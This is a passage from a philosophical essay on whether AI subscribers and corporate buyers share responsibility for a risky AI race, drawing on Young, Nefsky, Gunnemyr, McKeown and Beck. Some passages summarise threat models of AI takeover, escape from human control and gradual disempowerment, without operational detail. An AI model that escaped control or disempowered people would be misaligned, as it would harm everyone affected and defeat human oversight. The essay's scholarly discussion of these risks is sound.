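Nefsky's own answer, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), is that an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have been the same without it, even if the act had no chance of making a difference. Many people who meant to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 did not imagine that their own ballot would decide the election, but still thought it would help to elect her. Nefsky believes they were right.

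Some acts play a causal part without helping in this sense, because they are superfluous. Under Nefsky's test for harmful acts, as Kahn sets it out, there is reason to avoid an act if it could be part of what causes the harm and if the harm might still not happen partly because too few people act that way. Once the harm is certain, a further contribution is superfluous and there is no such reason to avoid it.

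By this test, paying OpenAI can help the race along. Nobody knows whether the race will end in disaster, and since OpenAI has trouble raising money, a lack of paying customers might slow the race. A payment to Google for its Gemini models is more likely to be superfluous, because Google could fund them from advertising. A subscriber therefore has a reason not to pay, but it may be weak. A contribution of a few billionths presumably gives a weaker reason than a large one, and an hour saved at work might outweigh it.

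Nefsky also thinks the expected-effect argument gives the wrong verdicts even if its arithmetic is right. In her example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, does without air conditioning and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike. If a trip by each causes the same emissions and gives the same pleasure, the expected effects are equal, so we must condemn both trips or neither. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green does anything wrong. Similarly, $20 from someone who keeps five AI subscriptions for amusement has the same expected effect as $20 from someone who pays for one month a year.

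A consequentialist could accept that Green's trip is wrong and add that she lives much better than Lavish overall. Nefsky prefers to say that drivers have an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty that leaves some choice about when to act on it. Drivers ought to forgo enough drives, so one Sunday drive can't show whether someone has failed in that duty. Young similarly holds that responsibility leaves people to judge how to act. Applied to AI, an imperfect duty means looking at a buyer's spending over months or years rather than at a single payment.

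Young needs some answer of this kind, because the doubt about purchases applies equally to her own remedy, which is for participants to join campaigns. As Nefsky points out, one more signature or protester is unlikely to change a government's decision. Anyone who dismisses a subscription as too small to matter should say the same about joining a campaign. Those who think that campaigners achieve something together have to explain what each of them adds, and the same explanation will apply to customers.

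Barry and Macdonald think that consumers could be liable even if they make no difference, much as two people who each start a fire can both be liable for burning down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. They would extend the liability model so that it only has to connect general classes of agents with an injury, instead of one customer with one victim. They cite the legal scholar Gunther Teubner, who suggested that the members of a network could pay for damage in proportion to their share in it. A $240 subscriber's share would again be a few billionths, but dividing the payment this way requires no claim about what would have happened without the subscriber. The rule suits damage that has already happened better than a danger that may never materialise.

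### Is taking part the right test?

A purchase can therefore count as a contribution without being decisive. Gunnemyr raises a different objection in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, arguing that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility.

To show that Young's condition is not necessary, Gunnemyr describes brothels in Thailand that buy teenage girls from their parents. Contracts bind the girls to work until the owner decides that they have paid off their price with interest. People who have never bought sex or profited from this trade might still be able to reduce it together with little sacrifice. Gunnemyr thinks that they would have a responsibility to do so, but Young's condition excludes them. Campaigners against the rhino horn trade do not usually buy horn either, and it would be odd to tell them that the problem is not their responsibility.

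The philosopher Maeve McKeown would answer by widening the process to the whole world economy, so that everyone who takes part in it shares responsibility for all the injustices within it. Gunnemyr finds it hard to believe that buying bread at a supermarket makes someone responsible for Thai brothels. He also thinks the wider condition still leaves out some people who are responsible. He imagines a community of scientists who live entirely outside the world economy and discover a cheap way to help garment workers, and he thinks they too would have a responsibility to use it.

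Young could reply more simply that outsiders may have an ordinary duty to help people in need without having political responsibility. Barry and Macdonald read her as separating the two. If so, Gunnemyr's examples show only that some outsiders ought to act too. But this reply does not answer his further point. Young's four parameters for deciding what to do largely concern what an agent can achieve, and Gunnemyr asks why ability should matter so much in deciding what people should do but not at all in deciding who is responsible.

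Gunnemyr uses the girls themselves as a counterexample to the claim that taking part is sufficient for responsibility. Some brothel owners lock them up and hurt them if they refuse to work, so nobody can reasonably demand that they campaign against the trade. Some garment workers would lose their livelihood by speaking out, and a single parent with several low-paid jobs may have no time for politics. Young could reply that her model leaves people discretion, perhaps including over when to act, and does not involve blame. Gunnemyr answers that some people never get a real opportunity to act, and that it makes no sense to criticise them for this, even gently.

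He considers a weaker condition, under which participants have a *pro tanto* obligation, meaning one that other obligations can outweigh. Those who lack a reasonable opportunity to act do not have it. A garment worker who could join a union, but whose family would then go short of money, has the obligation but is justified in putting her family first. A girl whom a brothel owner keeps locked up has no such obligation.

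Gunnemyr gives up participation as the basic test of responsibility. He thinks it seems to matter only because participants usually meet some other condition, such as benefiting from the injustice, having helped to cause it, being able to change it, or having ties with the people who suffer from it. AI buyers typically meet several of these conditions. They benefit from models that competition has made better and cheaper, they help to pay for the race, and they may be able to influence it if they act together. Communal ties add less, because an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, including those with no connection to a buyer.

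For an ordinary subscriber, it makes little difference whether we follow Young or Gunnemyr. They disagree about less typical people, such as a retired AI researcher who pays for no AI products but whose advice legislators would take seriously. Under Young's condition, she has no political responsibility for the race. On Gunnemyr's account, her capacity to influence legislators is enough to give her a responsibility, which may well be weightier than a subscriber's. His verdict is more convincing, since not having a subscription doesn't reduce the good she could do.

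Young's model also has trouble with buyers who quit. Gunnemyr asks whether selling one's shares in a clothing company would end one's responsibility, but he does not settle the question. If only present participation counts, a subscriber can end her responsibility by cancelling, although the developer keeps her money and the models it helped to build. She must stop funding the race altogether, however, and a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude has not done so. Barry and Macdonald object more generally that, because Young gives little weight to what people did in the past, those who ignored an injustice for years have no stronger reason to act than they would otherwise have had. If we count past benefit and past contributions, as Gunnemyr does, the former subscriber still has some reason to act, though a weak one if she paid only $240.

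An employee's responsibility is harder to judge if her employer imposes the tool, as at Deloitte. She takes part in some sense, and her work adds to the bill if her employer pays by usage. But the firm chose the tool and pays for it. If she would lose her job by refusing to use it, she either lacks a reasonable opportunity to refuse or has stronger obligations to the people she supports. She may still be able to do something short of refusing, such as asking how the firm chose its supplier, and if so, she has some responsibility. A small business whose accounting software now includes a model is in much the same position, though it may be able to switch software when its contract ends.

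## Can a model made for unjust distribution cover a risk of catastrophe?

Buying AI can count as taking part in the AI race, but Young's model assigns responsibility only to people who take part in a process that produces injustice. Her main examples, sweatshops and homelessness, are distributive harms, in which some people have unfairly worse conditions or prospects than others. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody better off than anyone else. Philosophers who apply her model to AI have written mostly about other harms, which resemble her examples much more closely.

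### Biased systems and data workers

*AI and Structural Injustice*, by Himmelreich and Lim, starts with a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program scored each patient's risk by predicting the cost of their treatment, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were and offered too few of them extra care. This could have happened without any programmer intending it. Himmelreich and Lim suggest that the lower spending may come from doctors' stereotypes, long distances to clinics and distrust of the medical system, all of which existed before the program.

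They compare the resulting responsibility to that of someone who accidentally spills water on a friend's laptop. The person deserves no blame but should still pay for the repair. The comparison shows that someone can have a duty without being at fault, though a spill has one identifiable cause and the hospital's error had many.

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that the injustice in medical AI begins before anyone writes code. Researchers tend to choose problems they can get money and digital records for. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, attracts 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Making a program equally accurate for every group would not change this. Lin and Chen conclude that engineers cannot remove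 the injustice alone and that nearly everyone in the system shares responsibility for reforming it. That includes ordinary people, who contribute to the injustice by using AI services and leaving the decisions to others.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) describes the AI case closest to the garment trade. It draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant of the people who prepare training data for AI models. Many of these workers live in East Africa and South-East Asia. They work very long hours on short contracts, under constant surveillance, for wages at or below subsistence level, and companies can easily replace them with workers in another country. Buddeberg thinks that AI's users know even less about these people than shoppers know about garment workers, partly because AI companies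 hide how much human labour their products need. Young's model applies here with hardly any adjustment, since a chatbot subscriber is connected to a data worker in much the same way as a shopper is to a garment worker.

Buddeberg briefly discusses physical dangers, especially from military AI. She compares the situation to the Cold War nuclear arms race, because the possibility that one side will use such systems seems to force everyone else to acquire them. She also calls for laws that would slow AI's development "so that we do not lose control over it". She says that such dangers require people to examine their norms "beyond the standard of justice", and here she relies on two German philosophers rather than on Young. Karl-Otto Apel held that all human beings share responsibility for finding and discussing the problems that humanity's collective actions create. Hans Jonas thought that fear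 should guide decisions about powerful technology more than hope. Young also cites Jonas in a footnote to her account of forward-looking responsibility, but the footnote doesn't provide a theory of catastrophe.

Nobody appears to have applied Young's model to customers whose payments finance a possible catastrophe. The nearest precedents concern climate change and war. *A Social Connection Model of Individual Responsibility to Face Climate Injustice* (Eizaguirre, 2023) applies the model to people who drive to work and eat meat, and credits Robyn Eckersley and Michael Sardo with earlier versions of the idea. Climate change suits the model because its victims already exist and are mostly poor. Climate disasters displaced 30 million people in 2020, and poorer countries suffer more despite emitting far less.

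War is a closer parallel to a sudden catastrophe. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that under Young's model, Americans' responsibility for unjust wars, such as the one in Iraq, means working to abolish the "war machine", including the foreign bases, that helps produce them. The article objects that the model plays down voters' guilt for re-electing George W. Bush. But if the article is right about the war machine, people can share responsibility for an ongoing process that makes disasters more likely, and the AI race might be another such process.

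### Does the AI race meet Young's definition?

In Young's definition, a structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving other people power or opportunity. The AI race is a social process, unlike an asteroid on course for Earth. The definition requires only a threat, so the harm need not have happened yet. People who work in a factory with blocked exits, one of the sweatshop conditions Young lists, are wronged even if no fire ever starts.

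Young's account of shared responsibility also supports applying the model to catastrophic risk, since it covers the risk of harmful outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. But she does not say how probable a harm must be to count as a threat, and experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In her phrase "systematic threat", "systematic" presumably means that the danger comes from the normal working of the process and not from bad luck. A race that rewards speed over testing could fit that description even if the probability of catastrophe were fairly low, though a one-in-a-billion chance would be too small to call a threat.

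The disadvantaged group is harder to identify. If AI caused human extinction, it would affect everyone equally, including the developers' chief executives, shareholders and customers. With climate change, the disadvantaged group is clear. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, reports that the richest tenth of the world's people produced 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015 and the poorest half only 7%, while the countries that emitted least tend to be the most vulnerable.

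People's positions before the catastrophe are far from equal, though. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot and an engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco would both die, but until then the engineer has a high salary, valuable shares and perhaps some say in how carefully the company tests its models. The farmer has the same risk and almost none of the benefits. She may gain something later, such as cheaper medicine, but many garment workers gained from their jobs too, and Young did not think this made the terms fair. If a catastrophe left survivors, people's chances of being among them would also be unequal. Jones recalls that during recent wildfires in California, private firefighters protected rich people's homes while prison inmates served in the public crews. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, people with money and good hospitals would have a better chance of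 surviving.

The race does have a disadvantaged group, but this inequality is not what would make extinction so terrible. If everyone on Earth owned an equal share of every developer and had equal access to its models, the unfair distribution would be gone, but the race could be just as dangerous. It might even speed up, because billions of new customers would bring in more revenue. Buyers who cared only about the inequality in Young's definition could campaign for cheaper access in poor countries and think they had done their share.

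Domination is a better reason to call the race unjust. Developers decide whether to train and release models that might kill millions of people, most of whom cannot stop them. Himmelreich and Lim hold that justice requires those who exercise power to justify it to the people subject to it. Nobody has justified the race to the farmer in Malawi or asked for her consent. On Pettit's view, a slaveholder dominates even the slaves he leaves alone. By similar reasoning, a developer that can risk other people's lives dominates them even if no harm results.

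This argument is easier to defend if it does not treat every risk imposed without consent as domination. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, but drivers need licences and must obey speed limits, and pedestrians can vote for the politicians who set those rules. AI developers are also subject to some rules, including the European Union's AI Act, but these checks are incomplete. Buddeberg notes that the Union has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI, and the farmer in Malawi cannot vote in Europe, America or China. The race therefore involves domination to the extent that the people at risk lack effective control over it.

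A second doubt is whether developers have the right kind of power. A slaveholder can tell a particular person what to do, but a developer cannot choose whom a catastrophe would kill, and would probably be as helpless as everyone else once it began. The developer can, however, choose whether other people run the risk. That is a serious power over them, though philosophers who think domination means directing people's conduct would not call it domination. Even this choice is limited if a developer that slows down loses its customers to a rival. Young's definition can accommodate that difficulty, because she attributes the threat to social processes and doesn't require a single master.

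The case for deprivation before any harm occurs is weaker. Death would deprive people of every capacity they have, but most of them now live much as they would without the risk. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, considers an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that could strengthen the case. Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity will die out after the people now alive have lived out their natural lives. He thinks many of their activities would come to seem pointless, including ones with no obvious connection to the future. If so, a threat of extinction could already deprive people of something important, their ability to find value in their own lives.

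McLaughlin doubts that climate change has had this effect so far. Many young people say humanity is doomed, but their fear and anger have not generally turned into complete despair. Their concern for humanity's future is also hard to separate from fear of what they and their families will suffer. The same doubts apply to AI. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years still study, marry and have children, so Scheffler's argument gives at most a weak reason to think the race deprives people of anything now.

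It is easier to say whether the harm is part of an ongoing process. The race that could lead to extinction is ongoing, and developers repeat the gamble with each more capable model. Extinction itself would be a one-off event, like Young's example of an oil spill, and would leave nobody to assign responsibility or accept it. In the earlier example of the blocked exits, the fire would also be a single event, but the owner keeps the doors locked every day, and other people can demand that he open them.

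Young's definition also has trouble covering people not yet born. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so the race would not have put any of them in a worse position. The definition is about groups of people under threat, and no one can dominate people who are merely possible. Someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of humanity's whole future needs a different theory. McLaughlin discusses one by the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that humanity has value in itself and that each generation has some reason to keep it going. McLaughlin thinks this reason is much weaker than the duty to prevent suffering. He also worries that a list of humanity's valuable qualities, such as rational thought and scientific knowledge, may reflect the ideals of one culture.

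Young's model can cover a catastrophe that leaves people alive under domination more easily than one that leaves nobody alive. If a small group used AI to take power permanently, people born in 2100 would have no say in how they live. Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect which couples meet and so which children are born. The people of 2100 could not complain that they would have been better off without the takeover, because without it they would never have been born. This difficulty matters less to Young, who defines injustice by whether people's social position puts them at others' mercy. A child born into slavery suffers an injustice even if her parents would never have met without the slave trade.

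### What a financial crisis reveals about the model

Financial crises also strike suddenly. In *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology*, Moellendorf (2021) considers the crisis that began with American mortgages in 2007. By 2009 the flow of private capital into developing countries had fallen by nearly 70% from its peak, and the money migrants sent home had fallen by about 6%. The World Bank estimated that the crisis would leave 64 million more people in extreme poverty by the end of 2010, and that between 30,000 and 50,000 children in sub-Saharan Africa might have died of malnutrition in 2009 because of it. No American homeowner or mortgage broker caused any of these deaths directly.

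Moellendorf agrees that this was a structural injustice. The channels that carry a crisis from one country to another exist before the crisis, and governments can choose to regulate them or to insure people against their effects. Nothing in his argument implies that a harm must be slow to count as a structural injustice. But he thinks Young's model is a poor guide to who is responsible.

Moellendorf first asks who counts as a contributor. If contributors are the people who follow an institution's rules, the homeowners who stopped paying their mortgages do not count, although mass defaults helped set off the crisis. If contributors are all the people who respond to the rules in any way, the term also covers workers on strike against those rules. Moellendorf suggests counting everyone who acts within the institution except those trying to change it. This works less well for AI. A campaigner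 might pay for ChatGPT and use it to write letters demanding limits on OpenAI, but OpenAI would still receive her $20. It seems better to say that she contributes to the race and is also trying to change it.

Moellendorf objects mainly to the responsibility that Young's model gives to victims. A poor producer of raw materials takes part in the world economy, so in Young's model she shares a responsibility to reform the financial system that ruined her. Moellendorf sees little use in telling her so, because if her own interests do not move her to resist, an academic theory of responsibility is unlikely to. He adds that blaming her for doing nothing would mean blaming a victim, but without blame it is unclear what force her responsibility has.

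AI buyers are potential victims too, but most of them are not poor or powerless, so the first part of this objection has less force against them. A bank with a large contract could influence a developer far more than a cocoa farmer could influence Wall Street. Self-interest also gives each buyer little reason to act. On the earlier illustrative figures, a $240 subscription adds about 0.28 expected deaths worldwide but raises the subscriber's own risk of death by only about 1 in 28 billion. Someone who cared only about herself would keep the subscription if it saved her a few minutes a month. Because nearly all of the danger falls on other people, telling her that she shares responsibility for it gives her a reason to act beyond self-interest.

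Moellendorf prefers to begin with people who benefit from an injustice. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting has done nothing wrong but should give it back. He thinks that those who grew richer after the financial crisis similarly owe something to those it made poor. He cites an estimate that the richest 1% of Americans received 91% of the gains from growth between 2009 and 2012. Applied to AI, this approach would put most of the responsibility on developers' shareholders and on companies that earn large profits by using the models, and little on a student with a subscription. But it cannot replace the argument about domination, because no catastrophe has happened yet, and these people have benefited from an injustice only if imposing the risk is already unjust.

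He adds a general duty to promote just institutions, which everyone has whether or not they contribute or benefit. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a pond should rescue the child, and a person who pushed the child in has an additional duty to do so. The example suits catastrophe because it involves no unfair distribution. If everyone ought to help prevent mass deaths when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, the farmer, the subscriber and the chief executive all have that duty, though they differ greatly in what they can do. Young's model can then explain why buyers have a further reason to act, since they help pay for the danger.

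### Does fairness already rule out catastrophe?

Climate activists often warn of human extinction, but McLaughlin observes that philosophers of climate justice seldom mention it. He thinks the way these philosophers set up their problem explains this better than a belief that extinction is too unlikely to matter. He rejects the latter explanation partly because scientists have done little research on very high temperatures, and partly because warming could lead to catastrophe indirectly, by making major wars more likely, spreading infectious disease or helping to bring down many social systems at once.

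Philosophers who write about climate change mostly debate who should pay to cut emissions and to protect people from the remaining warming. To know how much there is to pay for, they first need a limit on the damage climate change may do, which Simon Caney calls the Just Target. In one version he describes, everyone, now and in the future, must be able to get basic goods such as food, education and health care. Moellendorf would forbid warming that hinders efforts to reduce global poverty. Staying within either limit would also avoid extinction, so the philosophers never needed to discuss it. McLaughlin thinks they should reconsider leaving it out, because governments have failed to keep warming within these limits.

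Philosophers who apply Young to AI may have overlooked catastrophe for a similar reason. Lin and Chen want AI to help make society's structure more just, and a just society has to survive. But assuming that the pursuit of justice also protects survival is riskier for AI than for the climate. More warming generally does more damage, so a limit on warming strict enough to protect the poor also makes extinction less likely. Making AI fair doesn't give the same protection. A developer could pay its data workers well and sell a model that treats every group of patients equally, and its next model could still escape human control. Anyone who wants Young's model to cover catastrophe has to argue for that separately.

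McLaughlin sees the most promise in using the scale of the danger to decide what forms of protest people may use, though he leaves open how far they may go. The danger's timing also matters for Young's model, because her remedy, collective action, is slow. The campaign against sweatshops was already years old when Milwaukee's council passed its clothing rules. Sweatshops kept operating during those years, and the people inside suffered terribly, but campaigners could see what was happening and correct their mistakes. Workers could also tell them whether factory inspections helped.

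Campaigners against the AI race may not get a second chance. If the first clear evidence of a fatal danger is the catastrophe itself, reform will come too late. Before then, they have to rely on forecasts, safety tests and minor accidents, all of which are easier to dismiss than an injured worker's testimony. Young's model allows fast action, and a large group of buyers could demand a new testing rule this year, but the model sets no deadline. It also doesn't cover what buyers should do during reform, which is a reason to ask whether they should also refrain from buying when the harm may be near.

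### Sudden catastrophe and slow loss of control

The urgency depends on what kind of catastrophe people expect. According to Jones, early research on catastrophic risk concentrated on "error", such as researchers accidentally giving a superintelligent system goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, and "terror", such as a small group deliberately releasing an engineered virus. Later researchers focused more on dangers that build up through many people's ordinary behaviour. Jones cites "commons" risks, in which many people know that an activity does damage but continue it, as with burning fossil fuels. Buyers who fear the AI race and still pay for it fit this description.

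In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, typically a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic upheaval. Society can survive each disruption, but they interact and weaken its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

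Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People could permanently lose control of their societies through a long series of decisions that each seemed reasonable, without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone.

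Young's model fits these slow routes much better. Some people lose their jobs or their political influence while others gain wealth and power, so there is a disadvantaged group long before any collapse. People can see domination growing when employers and officials no longer have to answer to them. Many of the smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's account are themselves structural injustices, so reducing them would be worthwhile even if no collapse followed. Campaigners could also see whether their reforms were working.

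Buyers also play a larger part in gradual disempowerment than in a sudden catastrophe, where they mainly help pay for the models that cause it. In the gradual case, how they use AI matters too. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with Claude sends money to Anthropic and also stops depending on those people's work. A government department that does the same becomes a little less dependent on its citizens. These decisions resemble those of the landlords and developers in Young's story about Sandy, who each acted normally and helped produce a result that none of them chose.

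Even if the catastrophe is slow, Young's remedy has a time limit. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts because companies need customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, both will weaken as AI takes over more of the economy, and voters may lose influence too. A campaign that could succeed in the early years might be hopeless later, even without a dramatic event in between.

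Young's model supports a narrower claim about sudden extinction. It can explain why it is unjust for developers to impose the risk on people who have no control over it, and why customers who help fund the race share responsibility for changing it, but it cannot explain why the deaths of 8 billion people would be so much worse than an unfair distribution of risk. The ordinary duty to protect others from serious danger explains that better, and it applies to buyers whether or not the race meets Young's definition of injustice.

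## Are buyers free of blame?

Many of the customers who share responsibility for the AI race will do nothing about it. Young thought it was still a mistake to blame people in this position, partly because of how structural injustice arises and partly because of how people react to accusations.

Young's first reason is that nobody can trace a structural injustice to particular contributors. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) finds a further idea behind this, that people can hardly deserve blame for taking part in a global economy when they cannot avoid it.

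Only some AI buyers can use this defence. Everyone needs clothes, but most American businesses still manage without AI. A bank that signs a contract with Anthropic could have done without one, though at some disadvantage, whereas an employee who finds Claude installed on her work computer had no say. Nobody can connect the bank's payments with a particular accident, so nobody can work out what compensation the bank might owe. But people can deserve blame without causing harm, like a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* distinguishes who should bear the burden of putting a harm right from who is at fault, and finds that Young often seems more interested in fault.

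Young's other reason is that accused people become defensive. She wrote in 2003 that executives who believe activists are blaming them for factory conditions "rightly become indignant". But anger at Nike helped recruit shoppers, and the same review essay suggests that sweatshops attract more attention than extreme poverty partly because the public has a company to accuse.

Beck thinks the right tone depends on the audience. A softer approach may suit people who have just learned of their connection to an injustice. By 2020, though, most people had heard about sweatshops and climate change, and Beck thought indifference was the bigger obstacle. Most AI subscribers have probably never thought of their payments as funding a race, so Young's advice may be sound for them for now. But it is advice about what to say to people, and they may deserve blame even when telling them so would be unwise.

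### When people ignore their responsibility

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's view in a 2009 essay and again in her foreword to Young's book. She argues that if someone ought to do something and lets the chance pass, others can fairly blame them for the neglect. Suppose that a bank ought to question its AI supplier about safety during 2027, and by 2028 it has not done so. On Young's view, the bank had a responsibility in 2027 and still has one in 2028, but it was not at fault for neglecting it in between, which makes the responsibility hard to distinguish from a suggestion.

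Young accepted that people "can and should be criticised" for doing nothing, for doing too little or for making matters worse. Beck finds it unclear why such criticism can never amount to blame. Young might answer that her kind of responsibility does not require any particular act. A bank could press its supplier, support a new law or join forces with other customers, so nobody can fault it for skipping any one of these. Beck accepts this about single omissions, but a bank that did none of them would have no such defence. People can also deserve blame for specific acts that increase injustice. Beck's example is a rich person who spends large sums on lobbying for socially regressive policies. A comparable AI buyer would be a company that pays lobbyists to block safety tests because the tests might delay the next model it wants to use.

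On this view, buyers deserve blame for neglecting their responsibility, not for the purchase itself. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and campaigns hard for safety rules therefore deserves no blame.

Extinction creates a difficulty for Nussbaum that sweatshops do not, because nobody would be left to look back and blame anyone. But neglect is a fault even before it causes harm, as when a factory owner keeps the exits locked. People can therefore blame a negligent buyer now, although uncertainty about how great the danger is gives them a reason for some restraint.

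Beck revises Young's two models to allow for blame. He calls responsibility *interactional* when it concerns how an agent treats others directly, and *structural* when it concerns trying to change the rules and habits within which everyone acts. Agents can deserve blame for failing in either, and doing well in one does not make up for neglecting the other. For example, a company should cut its own greenhouse gas emissions and also help bring about laws that make everyone cut theirs. Similarly, an insurer that uses Claude to settle claims has to make sure the model treats policyholders properly, and also has to do something about the AI race.

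Beck applies both forms to organisations as well as individuals, and he thinks Young paid organisations too little attention. This suits the case of AI, where businesses provide most of the developers' revenue. He thinks a company's most important structural responsibility is to refrain from sabotaging good laws, which requires little of a bank that has never lobbied on AI. He does not say how much more an agent must do to escape blame. He does discuss one complete excuse, powerlessness, which comes from Arendt. Few AI buyers are completely powerless, though a lone subscriber comes close.

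### Could anyone powerful have prevented it?

*What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024) collects essays by philosophers and political theorists who disagree about how fault relates to structural injustice. In her chapter, McKeown classifies structural injustices by what powerful agents could do about them. An injustice is *pure* if nobody intended it, could foresee it, or can remedy it. It is *avoidable* if its effects are foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* if those agents keep it going because they benefit from it. McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible, and so potentially blameworthy, for avoidable and deliberate injustices. Everyone else has the blameless responsibility Young described.

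McKeown classes the threat of homelessness in Young's story about Sandy as avoidable, because researchers know how people lose their homes and governments have ways to prevent it. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A scheme that gave families in the South Bronx legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. McKeown classes sweatshops as deliberate, since the big clothing companies profit from cheap labour and lobby to preserve it, and she doubts that any injustice fits the "pure" category.

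The AI race is not a pure case either, because people inside the industry foresee the danger. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned on 8 September to raise the alarm. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable systems, said that senior employees are generally the most worried. However, Maxwell (2026), in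 *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low.

These are personal judgements that outsiders cannot check. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from newcomers. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, and resigning over the danger lends the denial some weight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, quotes both Coxon and Hubinger in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) and says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been equally candid a few days earlier. Marcus suspects some marketing and does not expect extinction, though he fears lesser catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens. He still concludes that the laboratories are doing something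 incredibly dangerous "knowingly and by their own admission".

Blame depends less on whether Hubinger's 10% is correct than on whether the people running the companies believe something like it. If they do, they are taking what they consider a large risk with other people's lives; otherwise, they are letting their staff mislead the public. Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best, and a developer could add that more careless rivals would take the lead if it stopped. That might justify carrying on, but no developer can claim to be unaware of the risk.

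Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply McKeown's scheme to a smaller contest among AI laboratories for the top scores on standard tests of their models' abilities. They argue that this contest sidelines poorer laboratories and work on less widely used languages. They call the injustice avoidable because the harms are now foreseeable and the richest laboratories could change how testing works, though it resembles a pure injustice in that no single company created it and most researchers mean well.

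"Avoidable" also fits the AI race as a whole, although no single developer could end it. Governments could bind every developer in their territory, and the leading developers could slow down a great deal if they agreed to. Whether the race is deliberate depends on what makes it unjust. No developer wants a catastrophe the way a clothing brand wants low wages. But if the injustice is exposing people to danger without giving them any control over it, developers benefit from it because they can release models sooner. A developer that lobbied against outside checks for that reason would be perpetuating the injustice deliberately. VandeHei and Allen describe companies that go full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation, and these are harder to classify.

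In her chapter, Browne, by contrast, treats untraceability as a defining feature of structural injustice, so if we can identify someone at fault for a harm, it is another type of injustice. She adds that an injustice can change from one type to the other. The AI race may be changing in this way, since each public warning makes it harder for developers to present the danger as nobody's fault.

McKeown sees customers as supporters of other people's power. She borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who observed that a teacher's grades give her power over students only because parents, universities and employers act on them. Consumers similarly help keep clothing companies powerful. McKeown does not judge all supporters alike, because powerful agents have more "elbow room" than ordinary people.

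Most large AI buyers have less influence over the AI race than their size suggests. Anthropic's average large customer provides roughly 0.003% of the company's revenue, and could not end the race alone any more than a student could. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more influence because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, and national governments have more because they can write laws as well as buy models. A bank is more like one of McKeown's landlords, who cannot end homelessness but can charge less rent and evict fewer tenants. The bank can use what influence it has over its supplier, and may deserve blame if it doesn't, but it would not deserve blame for the whole race.

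### Is ignorance an excuse?

A buyer with some influence may still say it did not know about the danger. The best evidence on what large companies acknowledge is Saeri and colleagues' search of company documents. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A keyword search found the passages about AI, a language model marked which of 24 risks each passage acknowledged, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. In June 2026 the researchers emailed 178 of the companies to invite corrections, and 16 responded.

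Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. The table lists the five risks that the 100 largest companies mentioned most, then three they hardly mentioned.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
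| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| AI acting against human goals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

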